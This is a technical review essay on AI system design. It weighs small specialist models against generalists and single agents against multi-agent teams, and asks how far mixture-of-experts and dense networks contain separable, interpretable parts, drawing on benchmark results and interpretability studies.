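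These benefits come more from being small and local than from being specialised. A small generalist can run on the same laptop, and its owner can let it search private documents without any training. Specialising still helps when capacity is tight. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a specialist never does worse on its own task than a generalist of the same width. The case for local specialists is therefore strongest when a device has one main job. Ten separate specialists of this size would take up 70 GB on a laptop, though adapters on a shared base would take much less.

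Political and commercial independence can justify a separate model even if it performs no better. South Korea's government supported Solar Open 2 as part of a programme to develop the country's own AI. Its developer, Upstage, kept a tokenizer designed with Korean in mind. Tokenizers split text into tokens, and the ones from global models produce 1.2 to 1.9 times as many for the same Korean text, which raises the cost of every request.

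A more distinctive advantage of modular systems is that each model can be updated separately. Medical guidelines may change every year, while software tools change with each release. In the system that Belova and colleagues describe, a hospital could add a model for rare diseases without retraining the other specialists. The general model that directs requests would still have to learn when to use the new model and how to combine its answers with those of the others, so someone would need to test the whole system again.

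Specialists also become outdated as general models improve. From Solar Open 1 to Solar Open 2, scores rose from 15.4 to 70.4 on the software test SWE-bench Verified and from 3.4 to 86.8 on Upstage's test of Korean office work. A specialist built on the older model would have needed a very large gain from its extra training to match Solar Open 2. Its owner would more likely have to rebuild it on the new base, and do so again with each generation.

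### Problems that cross domains

Belova and colleagues concede that real problems "rarely respect clean disciplinary boundaries". Their example is diabetic kidney disease, which may require specialist models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. Some of these models depend on others, as when the drug specialist can't check a dose until another model has assessed how well the kidneys work. The system therefore has to plan the order of the work, pass the right details between models and resolve disagreements.

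Suppose that a generalist handles each of the five parts correctly 95% of the time and that errors are independent. It gets the whole case right 77% of the time. Now suppose that specialists handle the parts instead, with five handoffs that each preserve the necessary information 98% of the time. All five handoffs succeed in 90% of cases, so to match the generalist, the specialists must be right about 97% of the time on each part, an error rate of 3% instead of 5%. They might well manage that in a difficult field, but a smaller improvement would leave the system less accurate than the generalist.

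Belova and colleagues propose a final stage that checks the combined answer against guidelines, physical laws or formal proofs. This could catch many errors in handoffs. A developer could add the same checks to a generalist, so the checks are a reason to prefer specialists only if separate parts make it easier to find where an error arose.

### Specialists against generalists in 2026

The most favourable results for specialists come from medicine. Belova and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 24,000 reasoning tasks from a medical knowledge graph, did significantly better than larger general models on 3,675 questions in 15 fields. A second, 14-billion-parameter model trained on questions that required following one to three links, then answered questions that required four or five. It outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest of these.

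These results show that a small model can learn to combine facts in ways it hasn't practised. They are weaker evidence about generalists, because they come from advocates of the approach and the questions closely resemble the training tasks. Ordinary medical work also involves incomplete records, unclear requests and problems from outside the graph. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which an independent test would need to include.

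Korean-language work offers another comparison, though Solar Open 2 is a generalist with a regional emphasis and its developer, Upstage, ran the tests. Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 across nine Korean benchmarks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 84.9. On 170 office tasks modelled on Korean workplaces, Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with more than six times as many parameters, scored 86.9. Specialising therefore seems to have made up for a large difference in size, but it didn't produce a clear lead over models not designed for Korea.

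The benefit was larger in conversation. In a blind comparison of 835 Korean replies, evaluators preferred Solar Open 2 44% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 27% of the time. Solar Open 2 did especially well on questions where a good answer depends on Korean norms or a Korean point of view. DeepSeek-V4-Flash remained ahead in fixing software, scoring 73.8 on SWE-bench Verified to Solar Open 2's 70.4.

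The case for specialists is much stronger when the task isn't mainly about language. Belova and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and argue that a language model should call such a system instead of guessing the structure itself. A general model can make that call as easily as a small orchestrator can. The resulting system is modular, but a generalist still interprets the request, chooses the tool and explains the output.

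## Trials of one agent against several agents

Developers can also divide work after training by giving parts of a task to several instances of a model. In controlled trials, such teams clearly beat a single agent when the parts of a task could run in parallel. They did worse when each step depended on the one before, and in a recent test with simulated customers, a single agent almost always beat them.

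### Arrangements and budgets

An agent is a model working in a loop, where it takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. A single agent keeps all of this in one record. Agents in a team keep separate records and have to describe their findings to each other in messages. These messages take tokens to write and read, and may leave out something important.

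Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents have no contact, and a final step joins their outputs without checking one against another.
- In a centrally coordinated team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents, checks their results and combines them.
- In a peer-to-peer team, the agents exchange findings over several rounds of debate and agree on an answer.
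- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

A fair comparison gives one agent and a team the same total compute. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the teamwork or the extra compute helped. Three agents that each do as much as one use three times the compute, and a single agent with that much could solve the problem three times and keep the most common answer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite several studies that took cost into account, most of which favoured the single model. In one of them, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than taking the most common of five answers, while costing up to ten times as much.

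Which tokens count towards the budget also matters. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Every member of a team has to read the instructions again, so a limit on all tokens would mostly penalise the team for rereading. Yang and Shi therefore limit only the tokens that agents write, which is more generous to teams.

### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues tested the five arrangements on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

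| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centrally coordinated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the single agent solved 34% of tasks, independent teams 35% and centrally coordinated teams 28%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so the small differences there could be due to chance.

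Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation and a third studies the effects on operations. A single agent worked through such sources one at a time and covered too few of them. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The team of agents used much of its budget on messages because it assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although any agent could have checked both instantly.

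The compute budgets were probably not as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for every arrangement, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps and the members of a centrally coordinated team up to 45 in total. The single agent also solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens as these teams, at nearly the same success rate, which suggests that the teams used more tokens. If the teams did use more compute, some of their gains may have come from it, and their losses are stronger evidence against them.

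Communication grows faster than team size. Under the paper's fitted formula, doubling a team from three agents to six roughly triples the number of turns. In a test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while peer-to-peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, peer-to-peer teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On the four benchmarks with the most tasks, for example, single agents failed 53% of the time and independent teams 63%, a ratio of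 1.2.

An orchestrator caught some mistakes. In 16 to 25% of cases, single agents overlooked something they had already established, compared with 8% for centrally coordinated teams and 24% for independent ones. Hybrid teams introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 12% of cases, and centrally coordinated teams in 2%.

### Whether stronger models gain less

A team has less room to improve on a strong single agent. In Kim and colleagues' fitted formula, adding agents changes the predicted performance in proportion to

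0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to solving about 45% of tasks. The resulting rule is to use a team below 45% and a single agent above it.

The rule gave the right answer in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent. After a correction for this, the term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant.

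Tests of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus gave the predictions mixed support. The best team raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. The gains were larger where the single agent was weaker, as the rule predicts. However, the formula wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, and picking the best of four teams after the trial makes the gains look larger.

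### Agents that serve users

Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 on about 7,950 customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They tested six models, and a language model played the customer. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor checked the company's rules. For each model and type of company, they measured how many tokens a single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile) and allowed the team four times as many.

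The team passed the researchers' basic checks that it was working in 13 combinations of model and company. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. The next table shows how the 1,950 conversations of each kind ended.

| Outcome | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the customer's problem | 1,362 | 768 |
| Made a wrongful change to the records | 55 | 43 |
| Failed to make a necessary change | 126 | 268 |
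| Ran out of budget | 0 | 666 |
| Failed in another way | 407 | 205 |

The separate agents were meant mainly to prevent wrongful changes, but the fall in such changes from 55 to 43 is too small to distinguish from chance. Conversations that ran out of budget account for about three quarters of the team's overall loss. The single agent had no budget limit in these runs, but a limit as large as the team's would hardly have affected it.

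In two combinations the single agent solved fewer than 45% of cases, so the rule predicted that a team would help. Instead, the success rate fell with a team, from 33% to 19% in one combination and from 34% to 12% in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the first team still scored 10 points lower than the single agent. The second matched the single agent, but typically wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

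These results are evidence against this team more than against teams in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing the list of tools that the database agent could use, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A correction raised that to 13 of 18 in a small test, but the researchers didn't repeat the main trial. With a different model playing the customer, one team beat the single agent by 10 points.

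The trial also didn't establish whether teams help less as models improve. Plotting the team's gain against the single agent's score would exaggerate such a trend, because a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the team's apparent gain by the same amount. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by using each model's score on the other two companies, but the estimate was too uncertain to show a trend in either direction.

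### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can sometimes take over a team's roles as well as its task. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each agent in several small teams into a skill. A skill is a set of instructions with a short description that the model uses to choose which skill to apply. One team had separate agents to break down, solve and check a mathematics problem. Li gave all three jobs to one copy of GPT-4o-mini, which did them in a single answer.

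The single agent scored lower than the team on school mathematics (92% against 94%) and higher on questions that require several facts (88% against 84%). Both scored 100% on programming, but that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. Li notes that a single agent can't replace teams that need independent attempts, private information, opposing sides in a debate or different underlying models.

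These agents had only three or four skills each. To test larger libraries, Li wrote up to 200 artificial skills and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to choose the right one for each request. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li calls this a phase transition and fits accuracy as

*A* / (1 + (*S*/*K*)^*g*)

where *S* is the number of skills, *A* is the accuracy with few skills, *K* is the number at which accuracy falls to half of *A*, and *g* sets how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o, *K* is 83.5 and *g* is 1.56, which gives an accuracy of about 67% with 50 skills, 42% with 100 and 20% with 200. That is a large decline, but a fairly smooth one.

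Models choose the wrong skill more often when skills are similar, even in a small library. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li replaced these with ten pairs that had similar descriptions, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. With ten skills and two lookalikes for each, the stronger model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Longer instructions made no clear difference. Choosing a category first and then a skill within it helped in initial tests.

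Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may handle much larger libraries. The underlying problem probably also affects a router choosing among many specialists with overlapping subjects.

### When to spread a fixed budget

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives conditions under which a team should beat a single agent with the same budget. In its main model, every agent answers the same yes-or-no question and the team takes a majority vote. An agent's edge is its probability of being right minus its probability of being wrong, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.10. A single agent's edge grows in proportion to *x*^*β*, where *x* is its compute, so extra compute adds little when *β* is small.

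A vote among several agents multiplies a small edge by about

*α* = *γ*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*f*)

Here *γ* is the fraction of an agent's edge that remains after it sends its answer in a message, and *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. *f* is the factor by which a vote would multiply the edge if the errors were independent. It is 1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five.

Suppose that *β* is 0.2, *γ* is 0.9 and the budget is 10,000 tokens. Five agents get 2,000 tokens each, and each sends a message of 200 tokens. Each message takes 400 tokens to write and read, so each agent has 1,600 left for its own work. If 1,600 tokens give an agent an edge of 0.10, then a single agent with all 10,000 has an edge of 0.10 × 6.25^0.2, or 0.144. The team's edge depends on how much its members share errors.

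| Correlation *ρ* | Multiplier *α* | Team's edge | Single agent's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.169 | 0.144 |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.153 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.129 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.144 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the team is more accurate than the single agent by less than half a percentage point, and only with a budget of at least 5,000 tokens. With a smaller budget, the messages leave too few tokens for the agents' own work. With a correlation of 0.9, the team does worse than any one of its members would alone, because the messages reduce accuracy more than the vote improves it.

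A larger team can vote in groups of five, then hold another vote among the groups, and so on. Each extra level needs about five times the budget, and the same increase would multiply a single agent's edge by 5^0.2, or 1.38. Spreading a large budget over groups of *b* agents beats spending it on one agent if *α* is greater than *b*^*β*, at least until the team's accuracy levels off. If *α* is less than 1, every extra level brings the team closer to guessing at random. Liu and colleagues also prove that *α* can't exceed the square root of *b*, so these large teams have no such advantage if a single agent's edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its compute.

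The researchers checked the theory only on simulated votes and didn't measure *β*, *γ* or *ρ* for any real model. In their main model, all the agents answer the same question, so it doesn't cover the benefit of dividing a search among them, which seems to explain the gains in financial analysis.

### Shared errors and mixed teams

Correlated errors also limit teams that average numerical estimates. If each estimate has a squared error of *v*, and messages lose nothing, the average of *N* estimates has an error of

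*v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*

With a correlation of 0.3, ten agents reduce the squared error to 37% of one agent's, and even an unlimited number can't reduce it below 30%.

A team of different models might share fewer errors than copies of one model, but this helps only if the added models are good enough. In the voting example, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the multiplier from 1.29 to 1.53. The mixed team still does worse than the copies if using different models lowers its members' average edge by more than about 15%.

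Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven centrally coordinated teams did worse than a team made only of the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 points. The six peer-to-peer teams did 2 points better on average, which could easily be chance. The paper gives two different baselines for the Claude teams, and by the lower one, a mixed, centrally coordinated team did better than a team made only of the stronger model.

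There is therefore no good evidence that mixed teams beat copies of the best available model. The trials don't rule this out, because 12 of the 13 teams combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, and none included models trained for different domains. The societies of specialists that some researchers propose would include such models, so they remain untested.

### What the trials leave open about training

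Kim and colleagues kept all the models' weights frozen and built most of their teams from copies of one generalist, so the gains on Finance Agent don't show that separately trained specialists would do better in those roles.

The teams' losses aren't evidence against specialists either. Many of the losses came from messages between agents and from exhausted budgets, and a router that sends each request to a single specialist avoids most of these problems. None of these trials trained the agents to work together, and such training might also make their messages shorter and more reliable.

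## Inspecting trained networks for separable and interpretable parts

A network trained as one unit might still contain parts that developers can use, understand or change separately. The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are hard to use separately because most tasks use nearly all of them, but a change to pretraining can make small groups of experts work without the rest. It is less clear that dividing a network into experts makes it easier to understand. Recent work suggests that the neurons of dense models are also fairly easy to interpret, and that a network can have interpretable neurons without having separable skills.

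### Whether a few experts can work alone

In a standard MoE, the router chooses experts separately for each token. A paragraph about kidney disease contains prepositions, numbers and names as well as medical terms. If these go to different experts, one paragraph can use most of the model. A hospital that kept only a few "medical" experts would then lose the ones needed for ordinary grammar.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed pretraining so that text from one domain tends to use the same experts. They had no domain labels, so they relied on the fact that the tokens of one document usually belong to one domain. For each document, the training procedure averages the router's probabilities for each expert and forms a pool from the experts with the highest averages. The router must then choose experts for every token in the document from that pool.

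Suppose a layer has four experts, each pool holds two of them, and each token uses one expert from the pool. The router gives the first token probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second token 0.10, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.40. The averages are 0.30, 0.325, 0.125 and 0.25, so the first two experts form the pool because they have the highest averages. The second token would have gone to the fourth expert, but that expert is outside the pool, so the token goes to the second.

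This rule conflicts with the usual load-balancing penalty, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts when it is computed over only a few documents. Wang and colleagues computed the penalty over many documents, so different documents could use different experts while the overall load stayed even. They also varied the pool size at random during training. With all 128 experts available, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 33.6 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, while one trained with random pool sizes scored 38.1.

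The final EMO model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. To prepare it for one domain, the researchers ran a few example questions through it, ranked the experts in each layer by how heavily the router weighted them, and deleted all but the top-ranked ones. On exam questions grouped by subject, keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for a standard MoE with the same architecture and training data. Keeping 12.5% lowered EMO's score by about 3 points and the standard model's by about 15. A more compute-intensive method of choosing experts didn't prevent the standard model's large drops.

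Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so these losses are larger than they look. EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts and 39.9 with an eighth of them, so it lost about a sixth of its lead over guessing. The standard MoE scored 42.4, and a 15-point drop would leave it at 27.4, barely better than guessing.

The next table gives MMLU scores for EMO and for a standard MoE that followed the pool rule only during the final 50 billion tokens of training.

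| Experts kept | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 50% | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 25% | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 12.5% | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 6.25% | 36.1 | 32.1 |

A developer can therefore make an existing MoE partly modular with about 5% more training, but following the rule from the start gives better results. With only a quarter of its experts, EMO's weights take up roughly 7 GB instead of 28 GB. In shorter training runs, a group of 32 experts taken from EMO did at least as well as a standard MoE trained with only 32. That advantage disappeared on MMLU's "other" category, which the researchers left out of their averages because it mixes subjects. The method therefore suits narrow uses, where the alternative would be a small general model.

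The full model seems to pay a small price. EMO scored lower than the standard MoE on four of five test suites:

| Test suite | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO also did worse on the same four suites in the shorter runs, so the deficit is probably real, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching. Nobody has measured whether the deficit grows or shrinks in larger models.

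EMO's groups of experts are also only partly independent. When the researchers fine-tuned a group of 32 and put it back into the full model, the full model improved, but less than the group had improved by itself. FlexOlmo's separately trained experts are easier to replace or withdraw, but someone has to divide the data in advance, whereas EMO's divisions emerge during training.

### What experts specialise in

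Researchers have described experts as specializing in grammar, subjects or narrow operations. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts each model used for them. In the standard MoE, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they were subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. The standard MoE also used much the same experts for most pairs of web domains, while EMO used clearly different ones.

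Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts in standard MoEs perform narrow operations. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they found the passages where its output, scaled by the router's weight, was largest. A language model read 20 of these passages and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. Another language model then used the description to tell 10 passages in which that expert was active from 10 in which others were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of selected passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are selected. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Others complete chemical names, continue patent documents or expand abbreviations from role-playing games.

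These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets looks grammatical to someone who studies its tokens, and mathematical to someone who studies the documents they come from. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their use of all the experts, whereas Herbst and colleagues described one expert at a time by its strongest effects. Wang and colleagues also found that division by subject varies with depth, with little in the early layers of either model and more in the later ones. EMO's clear subjects come from its training rule, so they don't contradict the narrower roles that experts have in other models.

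The descriptions are less reliable than their scores suggest. One expert was described as predicting verbs of achievement because a few example passages contained words such as "dominate", but it also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Herbst and colleagues tested 30 experts from OLMoE, an open MoE, on new sentences written to match the descriptions. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should act on "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. But only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer run on any token, so an expert needs little more than to be selected to reach the top eight.

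The router left the expert idle about 80% of the time when given sentences written for other experts. That is no better than chance, since an expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens if the load is even. The test therefore supports the claim that the router sends suitable tokens to the described experts, but it is weak evidence about how much those experts affect the answer. The researchers calculated each expert's contribution but didn't check it by removing experts.

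Experts that specialise in subjects are more useful to a developer who wants separable parts than experts that perform narrow operations. Deleting the expert that completes chemical names wouldn't remove the model's knowledge of chemistry, and might also damage its handling of medical text. This probably explains why small groups of experts fail in standard MoEs even though many individual experts have recognisable roles.

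### Superposition in sparse models

Experts could still make a network easier to read by reducing superposition, the storage of features as overlapping directions. A layer with two neurons can give each of two features its own neuron, or it can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. With three, when one feature is fully active, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A later step that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error if only one feature is active, but if two are active at full strength, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

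An MoE can avoid some of these errors, because features that it sends to different experts can't interfere. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), using toy networks that compress a list of 100 numbers, many of them zero, and then reconstruct it. The dense network compressed the list to 20 numbers, and the MoEs divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most superposition, and among the MoEs, superposition fell as the number of experts rose.

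The dense network also reconstructed the list more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the MoEs gained experts. The dense network had a computational advantage, since it used all 20 numbers on every input and the MoEs used four or five. Still, at equal total size, less overlap came with a higher loss, so removing superposition may reduce capacity.

In a test of 100 small MoEs with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not store even one feature without overlap when training began from ordinary random weights. Giving each expert its own set of features at the start reduced that number to 335. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real language models, which have attention, many layers and unknown features.

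### Searching for clean neurons

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoEs with six dense models, using a *k*-sparse probe, a simple classifier that can read only *k* neurons. For a concept such as "this token is a verb", they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were verbs. For each neuron *j*, they computed

*a*ⱼ = |average activation on verbs − average activation on other tokens|

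The probe used the *k* neurons with the largest differences. It was trained on three quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest. If a probe with one neuron works well, that neuron tracks the concept by itself, whereas if the probe needs 64, the concept is spread across several neurons.

The probes tested for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and computer code, and simple properties such as containing a digit. They worked better on MoEs than on dense models, most clearly when a probe could read only one neuron. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of parameters. Among MoEs, those that ran a smaller share of their experts on each token tended to have neurons that matched single concepts more cleanly. Most of the 58 concepts are easy to define from the text alone, so the probes reveal little about how the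 models store facts, plans or reasons for an answer.

The comparison also gives MoEs more chances to score well, because for each concept Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert from any layer of an MoE. They describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the best expert. If they chose the expert by its test score, some of its lead over the dense layer would be due to chance.

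The next table estimates how large this effect could be, assuming that the router spreads tokens evenly, probes make independent errors and every probe has a true accuracy of 80%.

| Model | Experts active | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
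| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Luck alone would put MoEs ahead of the dense model and sparser MoEs ahead of denser ones, which is the pattern Herbst and colleagues found. The calculation can't show how much of the measured difference is luck, because real probes differ in true accuracy. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect of luck. Even then, a fair comparison would have to match the number of neurons searched, because OLMoE has about a million and OLMo-7B about 350,000.

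A second possible bias comes from the router. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens it received, and they acknowledge that the router already acts as a coarse filter. They balanced verbs and other tokens before dividing them among experts, so some experts may have received mostly verbs. If 90% of an expert's tokens were verbs, a probe that always answered "verb" would have an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation.

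inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports a more direct check. In two MoEs, a standard clustering method (k-means) divided the tokens into groups in place of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective as they had with the router's own groups, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting of tokens. Sorting can still help someone who inspects an MoE, since the router's choices are visible. But if ordinary clustering works nearly as well, an inspector could sort the tokens of a dense model in the same way. The result may not hold for every MoE, because some routers depend much less on the identity of the token.

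### Readable neurons in dense models

The case for sparse models rests on the assumption that dense ones are hard to interpret. This was the prevailing view when Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore began to train additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts they thought were mixed together in individual neurons.

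In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, about 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata found dense models and MoEs roughly similar.

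Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have started by detecting just one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained an old image network with an improved architecture but the same size and data. Nearly all the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. On this account, a network with too little capacity learns broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones, so small dense networks could also be interpretable.

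Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Other studies have used measures that rely less on this judgment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested an MoE with 35 billion total parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, though some combined unrelated functions.

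In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's calculation. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that each neuron has one job, because a neuron can add the same concept in response to unrelated triggers. For example, one neuron in a dense Llama model adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

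A large model can be hard to follow even if every neuron is interpretable, because it uses so many of them on each token. Inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to 286,000.

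These results weaken the argument that developers need MoEs to understand their models. They don't rule out an advantage for MoEs, because no one has applied the same measure of a neuron's function to matched dense and sparse models trained on the same data.

### Skills that share neurons

A neuron can have one function and still contribute to many skills. For example, a neuron that detects opening brackets might help with programming, mathematics and chess notation. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

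Michaud and colleagues tested whether they could separate skills by pruning (deleting) neurons. They trained small networks on two groups of the parity tasks they had used to study how skills build on one another. They then measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the first group's composite task, and pruned those with the smallest effect first. Performance fell quickly, but 1,000 more training steps restored it at higher levels of pruning.

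Even after the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive, a little training on the other group often restored some of the unwanted skill. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one permanently. The outcome depended on the random initial weights, so a developer couldn't rely on pruning to remove a skill permanently.

The researchers obtained better separation by training on the wanted task with a penalty on each neuron's weights:

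loss + *λ* Σ |*w*ⱼ|

Here *w*ⱼ is the list of weights into and out of neuron *j*, and |*w*ⱼ| is its length. A neuron's penalty is lowest when all its weights are zero, so training moves the skill into fewer neurons. More neurons could then be deleted without losing the wanted skill, and further training no longer restored the unwanted one. As with EMO, the parts became separable because training rewarded separability.

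Real language models were harder to separate into parts. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model with about 1 billion parameters, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the neurons that scored as least important for Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random, once both pruned models had a moderate amount of further training on code. These scores, at least, didn't identify distinct sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons.

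In EMO, by contrast, performance soon fell to chance when the researchers kept only a random set of experts. Those random sets received no further training, which is an important difference between the tests. But when the researchers chose the experts well, EMO kept most of its ability before any retraining. That is better evidence of separable parts than recovery after retraining.

Pruning can still be an efficient way to make a specialist. For a given amount of data, a pruned and retrained Llama reached a lower loss on Python than a model of the same size trained from random weights, whether or not that model learned from a larger teacher. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else their pruned language models could do, so the models may have kept many abilities unrelated to Python. This matters if the aim is to remove an ability rather than to save memory.

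### What messages between modules reveal

Experts inside an MoE exchange lists of numbers, while the agents in a team usually exchange text. People can read that text without interpretability tools and see which agent asked for what. In their customer service trial, for example, Yang and Shi could compare the orchestrator's orders with the changes to the company's records to see which orders had gone wrong. A similar failure between two layers of a single network would be much harder to find.

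Text is easy to read partly because it carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, and a 200-token message carries at most about 3,300. A single layer's output for one token takes up about 65,000 bits if it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Much of that output is probably redundant or irrelevant, but a message necessarily omits most of what the module computed while writing it.

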